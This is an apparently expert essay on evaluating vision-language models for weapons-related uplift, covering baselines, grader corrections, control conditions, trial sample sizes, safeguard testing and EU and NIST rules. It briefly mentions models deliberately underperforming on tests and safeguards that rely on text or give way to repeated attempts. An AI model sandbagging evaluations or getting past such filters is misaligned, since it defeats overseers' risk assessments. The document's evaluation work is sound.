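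Sending private questions to a company's model puts them on the company's computers. To address this, signatories to the European Commission's Code agree not to train on outside evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without permission.

The model should answer in its own words, because multiple-choice options can include the one possibility a beginner would never have considered. But a model can then score well by listing many possible causes. One solution is to ask the model what to change first, and to count how many changes the user must try before the experiment works.

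### Fair baselines and tested graders

An expert baseline is fair only if the experts get the same photographs, beginner-worded questions and instructions about what to include, along with comparable access to reference material. They should also specialise in the procedure shown. Evaluators should publish how many experts took part and how much their scores varied. A second baseline, of novices with only the internet, is just as useful because it comes closer to what a would-be attacker could do without the model.

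Graders shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote the answer. This is hard to arrange if the models write much longer answers than the experts, which is another reason to require a standard format. If a model does the grading, human experts should grade a random sample of the answers from both people and models, including answers that failed.

The sample allows a correction. Let t be the true share of good answers, s the share of good answers that the grader passes, and f the share of bad answers that it passes by mistake. Then

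observed score = s × t + f × (1 − t)

If a grader passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a model with a true score of 30% will appear to score 42.5%, and one with a true score of 50% will appear to score 57.5%. The grader's errors raise both scores and shrink the gap between them from 20 points to 15.

The best way to check a model's advice is to follow it. Cai reports that SecureBio has tested some model-generated protocols in a laboratory. Testing advice about a failed chromatography experiment takes only a strip of filter paper, so evaluators using harmless tasks could check the answers to most of their questions this way.

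### Repeated runs and strong elicitation

A model can give different answers to the same question, so an evaluator should run each question several times and report two figures. The average score applies to a user who takes the first answer. The share of questions with at least one good answer in, say, five runs applies to a user who can recognise a good answer or test each one. Evaluators have to measure this share directly rather than estimate it from the average, because runs tend to repeat the same errors.

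Evaluators should publish the uncertainty in their scores. *MMBU*, a test of biomedical image understanding, gives 95% confidence intervals for the scores of 21 models. NIST's *New Report* announces guidance on using statistical models to make benchmark results more valid.

Because tools made such a difference on VIALS, a sound evaluation would test a model twice, once in the ordinary phone app and once with code execution, zooming, the original image files and a generous token limit. The app result shows what a typical novice gets today, while the tool-assisted result is closer to what a determined user could get and to what the app may offer next year.

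Under the European Commission's Code, tests must give the model tools at least equal to those people will probably use with it, and must minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with these requirements. For example, it notes that Anthropic varied the computing power available to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some tests and reported results for five attempts in some weapons-related tests.

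### Two controls that separate vision from knowledge

In the text-only control, the evaluator should tell the model to give its best guess, since otherwise the output may just be a request for the missing picture. A second control replaces the picture with an expert's written description.

Here are invented scores for three models, all of which get 45% with photographs.

| | Question alone | With photograph | With expert's description |
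|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 45% | 85% |
| Model B | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| Model C | 43% | 45% | 47% |

Model A knows what to do about most failures once someone tells it what is visible, but it extracts little from the photograph. Model B gets nearly everything it can use from the photograph and lacks the knowledge to solve the other half of the questions. Call the scores Q, P and D, from left to right. The share of the useful visual information that a model extracts is then roughly

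(P − Q) / (D − Q)

which is 5/45, or 11%, for Model A and 35/40, or 88%, for Model B. The formula is of little use for Model C, which gains almost nothing from either the photograph or the description. Either the wording gives away the answers that can be had, or the model cannot use what it is told. Having experts answer under the same conditions would settle which. If their scores rise from 40% to 90% with the photograph, the questions do depend on the picture.

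The three models need different precautions even though their image scores are identical. Blocking photographs would remove most of Model B's help but hardly any of Model A's. Anyone who can describe a failure as well as an expert already gets 85% from Model A with a typed description.

Few novices can do that, so a third control is worth adding, in which the volunteer who took the photograph also describes the failure in words. If Model B scores 25% with the volunteers' descriptions, photographs add 20 points for those volunteers. That gain is a better estimate of V − T, the uplift due to vision, than the 35-point gain over giving the model no information.

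A description can easily reveal too much. For example, "The ink line is under the water" reports what is visible but also gives most of the diagnosis. The expert who writes the description should therefore not know the cause, and should describe everything visible, including details that prove irrelevant. The laboratory safety test that labelled objects as flammable shows how much a helpful label can inflate a score.

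Matched pairs are another way to check whether a model uses the image. The evaluator asks the same question, such as "Why didn't my colours separate?", about two photographs. In one, the ink line is under the water, and in the other, the pen contains only one dye. A model that ignores the picture and always answers that the ink line was under the water would score 50% if each answer counted separately, but zero if it had to get both answers in a pair right.

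All this multiplies the number of runs, but large tests can manage it. *MMBU* (2026) reports a comparison between question-context and image conditions.

### A trial with four groups

Question tests cannot show whether a novice would carry out a model's advice successfully. To test that, evaluators need to randomly assign people to four groups that work on the same proxy task with the same internet access. The first group has only the internet. The second also has a text-only model, the third a model that takes photographs as well as text, and the fourth a model with live video.

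| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Text-only model minus internet only | Help from the model's text (T − N) |
| Photographs minus text-only model | What photographs add (V − T) |
| Live video minus photographs | What continuous viewing adds |
| Live video minus internet only | All the help together |

The three model groups should use the same model and the same screen, and differ only in whether image input is switched on. The evaluators have to supply the phones, because otherwise someone in the text-only group could send a picture to another app. Everyone should take photographs for the record, whether or not the model receives them, since taking a picture may itself make a beginner look more closely. The internet groups should be able to post pictures on forums, which Hong and colleagues' participants could not do.

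If the model is allowed to interrupt during live video, the test changes two things at once, because the model both receives moving images and gives unrequested advice. A fifth group, in which the model receives video but answers only when asked, would separate the two. Evaluators should also fix the camera in place and publish the frame rate. Otherwise a poor result may only reflect a camera pointed at the wrong end of the bench or software that missed the movement.

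The choice of proxy task could decide the result. The trial will overstate the value of photographs if nearly all the mistakes in the task are visible, and understate it if most are invisible, like the suspect water in New York. Specialists would have to choose a harmless task whose mix of visible and invisible mistakes is similar to that of the work they are worried about, which they could do without publishing the comparison.

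The main analysis should count every participant in the group they were assigned to, including people who drop out and people who never send a picture.

### How many people it would take

Suppose 10% of one group succeed and 20% of another. The usual approximation for the number of people per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 10% and 20%, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196. The trial therefore needs about 200 people per group, and 800 in all.

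| Success rates to tell apart | People per group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 69% | about 100 | 400 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | 800 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 | 1,160 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 | 2,720 |
| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 | 4,360 |

The last row may be the relevant one. If the model's text raises success from 10% to 20%, the benefit of adding photographs has to be measured against 20%, and detecting a gain of five points would take more than 4,000 people. Testing three comparisons at the 5% level also creates up to a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a stricter level to bring that chance back to 5% raises the 200 people needed to about 260.

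If 800 people each spent 156 hours in the laboratory, the maximum in Hong and colleagues' trial, the total would be almost 125,000 hours. Paying them an assumed $20 an hour would cost about $2.5 million, not including staff, materials and a building with enough benches. A 20-hour task would cut participants' pay to $320,000.

Evaluators can also save money by choosing an easier task. A rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds of success by 2.25. A rise from 50% to 69% does the same but takes half as many people to detect. However, help with an easy task may not predict help with a hard one. Evaluators could also drop the internet-only and video groups and test only whether photographs add to the help that text gives. That leaves 400 people, but the trial would not measure total uplift.

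Even a short trial is too slow to repeat for every new model. The European Commission's Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. A sensible compromise is to run the trial occasionally and keep the photographs participants took when they were stuck, with a record of what fixed each problem. These would make a good private question set for later models, and would show whether scores on the questions are related to success at the bench.

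### Testing with and without safeguards

A test of what a model can do should use a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a refusal hides the ability. Under the European Commission's Code, evaluators get access to such a version, and companies compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk once safeguards are in place.

A harmless proxy task cannot measure how well safeguards work. Whether a filter blocks a photograph of baker's yeast can reveal over-refusal, but not whether the filter would stop a dangerous request. To test that, evaluators need realistic harmful requests, which they must keep secret, and harmless requests that look similar. Each harmful request should come in two versions, one with the dangerous part in the text and one with it only in the picture. A lower block rate for the second version would show that the filter relies on words.

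Evaluators should report refusals, good answers and bad answers separately, so that readers can apply whichever rule suits their question. They also need to be careful when combining tests of the unprotected model with tests of its safeguards. Suppose an unprotected model gives good advice on 60% of harmful requests, and safeguards block 95% of them. If blocking doesn't depend on how good the answer would have been, 3% of single requests yield good advice. But someone who makes ten attempts has a 40% chance of getting at least one answer, good or bad, if the attempts are independent and nobody suspends the account.

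General guidance offers little help here. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), an international network's advice on automated evaluations, covers neither adversarial testing of safeguards nor how to interpret results. NIST describes existing safeguards as often brittle and methods for evaluating them as immature.

### Secret questions and outside checks

Evaluators cannot publish photographs of dangerous work with model answers, but outsiders have little reason to trust a score from a test they cannot examine. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, an American programme on harmless subjects, shows one way to reduce this problem. It runs developers' models on data that the developers never see, protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information (a legal category for sensitive government material), and publishes the results. According to NIST,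 the first three tasks use vision-language models to analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Participation is voluntary, and the programme has few datasets so far. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new tasks. But the arrangement, in which a government institute holds the questions and developers submit their models, would suit a weapons-relevant test.

Evaluators could safely publish the details that AISI left out, such as the numbers of questions and experts, as well as the scoring rules and the results under each control. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the question set before testing, so that an auditor could confirm that nobody swapped the questions after the results came in.

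A harmless version of the secret test would help more. Evaluators would write it the same way, with yeast plates and felt-tip pens in place of anything dangerous, and publish it in full. They would then run both tests on perhaps twenty models. If the models that do well on one also do well on the other, outsiders can use the public test as a rough substitute. If they don't, the evaluators still learn that the harmless tasks are poor proxies.

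Under the European Commission's Code, companies give the EU's AI Office their full safety report on each model, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from every relevant test. Five samples are enough to reveal a badly written question but far too few to check a score, though the Office can ask for more. Companies publish a summary of the report only where one is needed, with sensitive parts removed.

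### What the rules say about images and video

The European Commission's Code comes closest to requiring image tests. Companies must evaluate models "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk" (modalities are types of input or output, such as text, images or video). The Code also lists the ability to process several modalities as a possible source of risk. However, the company decides which modalities are relevant, and the Code does not specifically require a text-only control. A company could therefore meet this requirement with a mixed test whose overall score does not show how much the images contribute.

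One provision lets a company skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, partly on the basis of short benchmark tests. A new model may match the old one on text but have far better vision. The benchmarks must also cover the relevant modalities, so relying on text tests alone would be questionable.

The Code is voluntary and covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. The chairs who led the drafting expected its obligations to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

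American guidance is more scattered. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft advice on testing language models and AI agents. A later draft framework for designing custom tests explicitly includes multimodal models, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The framework is general and does not specify an image test for weapons risks.

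Anthropic and OpenAI have applied their danger thresholds to what a model enables a person to do. The thresholds therefore cover advice based on a photograph as much as advice based on text, which is sensible. But they don't by themselves require a company to measure the two separately, and the companies rarely publish separate results.

### From a score to a release decision

A company should decide before testing how it will respond to each pattern of results, because it is easy to find fault with a test after an inconvenient score.

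| Result without safeguards | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Low score, even with tools | No special limits on images, and a new test when the model or its tools improve |
| High score, nearly as high without the picture | Safeguards on the subject matter, since blocking images would achieve little |
| High score that depends on the picture | Safeguards that demonstrably work on images, in place before release |
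| A trial shows substantial uplift from photographs | Vetted access to image input for the work concerned, or a delay |

A question-and-answer test should not be the only basis for judging whether a model is dangerous, because a high score is weak evidence of real danger, as Ho and Berg argue. NIST adds that models may look dangerous on inexpensive tests and less so under realistic conditions. It also limits its guidance to marginal risk, the additional risk that a model introduces. That risk may be small where open models already read photographs equally well.

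A trial that finds no significant difference doesn't prove safety, because it may be too small to rule out a meaningful one. Suppose a company has said it will restrict images if photographs raise novices' success rate by more than five percentage points. In a trial with 200 people per group, 20% succeed with text and 22% with photographs. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +10 points, so the company cannot rule out a rise above its limit. It should either run a larger trial or act as though the limit may have been passed.

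Companies that sign the European Commission's Code must apply a safety margin for this sort of reason. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. Companies may go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, and they must update their report if a change undermines that judgement. The Code gives new tools as an example of such a change, so adding a zoom function to an app might count, even though the underlying model stays the same.

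### Gaps by type of weapon

Nearly all the public evidence comes from biology and chemistry. There seem to be no published tests of vision-language models on image tasks specific to nuclear, radiological or explosive weapons.

| Type | Official guidance | Public evidence on images |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Named in the EU Code and NIST's draft, with a NIST appendix | AISI's image questions, the Virology Capabilities Test, laboratory trials |
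| Chemical | The same | Harmless chemistry problems, diagrams and laboratory scenes |
| Nuclear | Named in both, without an appendix | No specific test apparent |
| Radiological | Named in both, without an appendix | No specific test apparent |
| Explosive | Not on the EU Code's list of specified risks | No specific test apparent |

Governments may well have run more tests than they have published. NIST expects government agencies to study sensitive misuse risks in classified settings, and the EU Code mentions proxy evaluations for classified material. Outsiders cannot tell whether any such tests include images.

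Some existing results probably carry over, because a model that misreads a pressure gauge in a factory will misread it anywhere. But skill at judging a yeast plate is weak evidence of skill at judging metalwork, which matters much more for nuclear weapons. Evaluators could fill part of that gap with ordinary engineering tasks, such as finding a poor weld or a badly cut screw thread in a photograph. For radiological work, they could start with the radiation meters that schools use.

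Some of the gaps are more worrying than others. NIST points out that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk far more than a model does. This applies most strongly to nuclear weapons, because they require fissile material, which advice on photographs cannot supply.

The risk from explosives is harder to judge. The materials are easier to get, so advice could matter more, but Breivik's case suggests that a model may have less to add. Because a realistic trial would endanger the volunteers, evaluators would have to rely on tests with secret questions and tests of safeguards, with an internet-only baseline to show whether the photographs gave novices anything they could not already find online.
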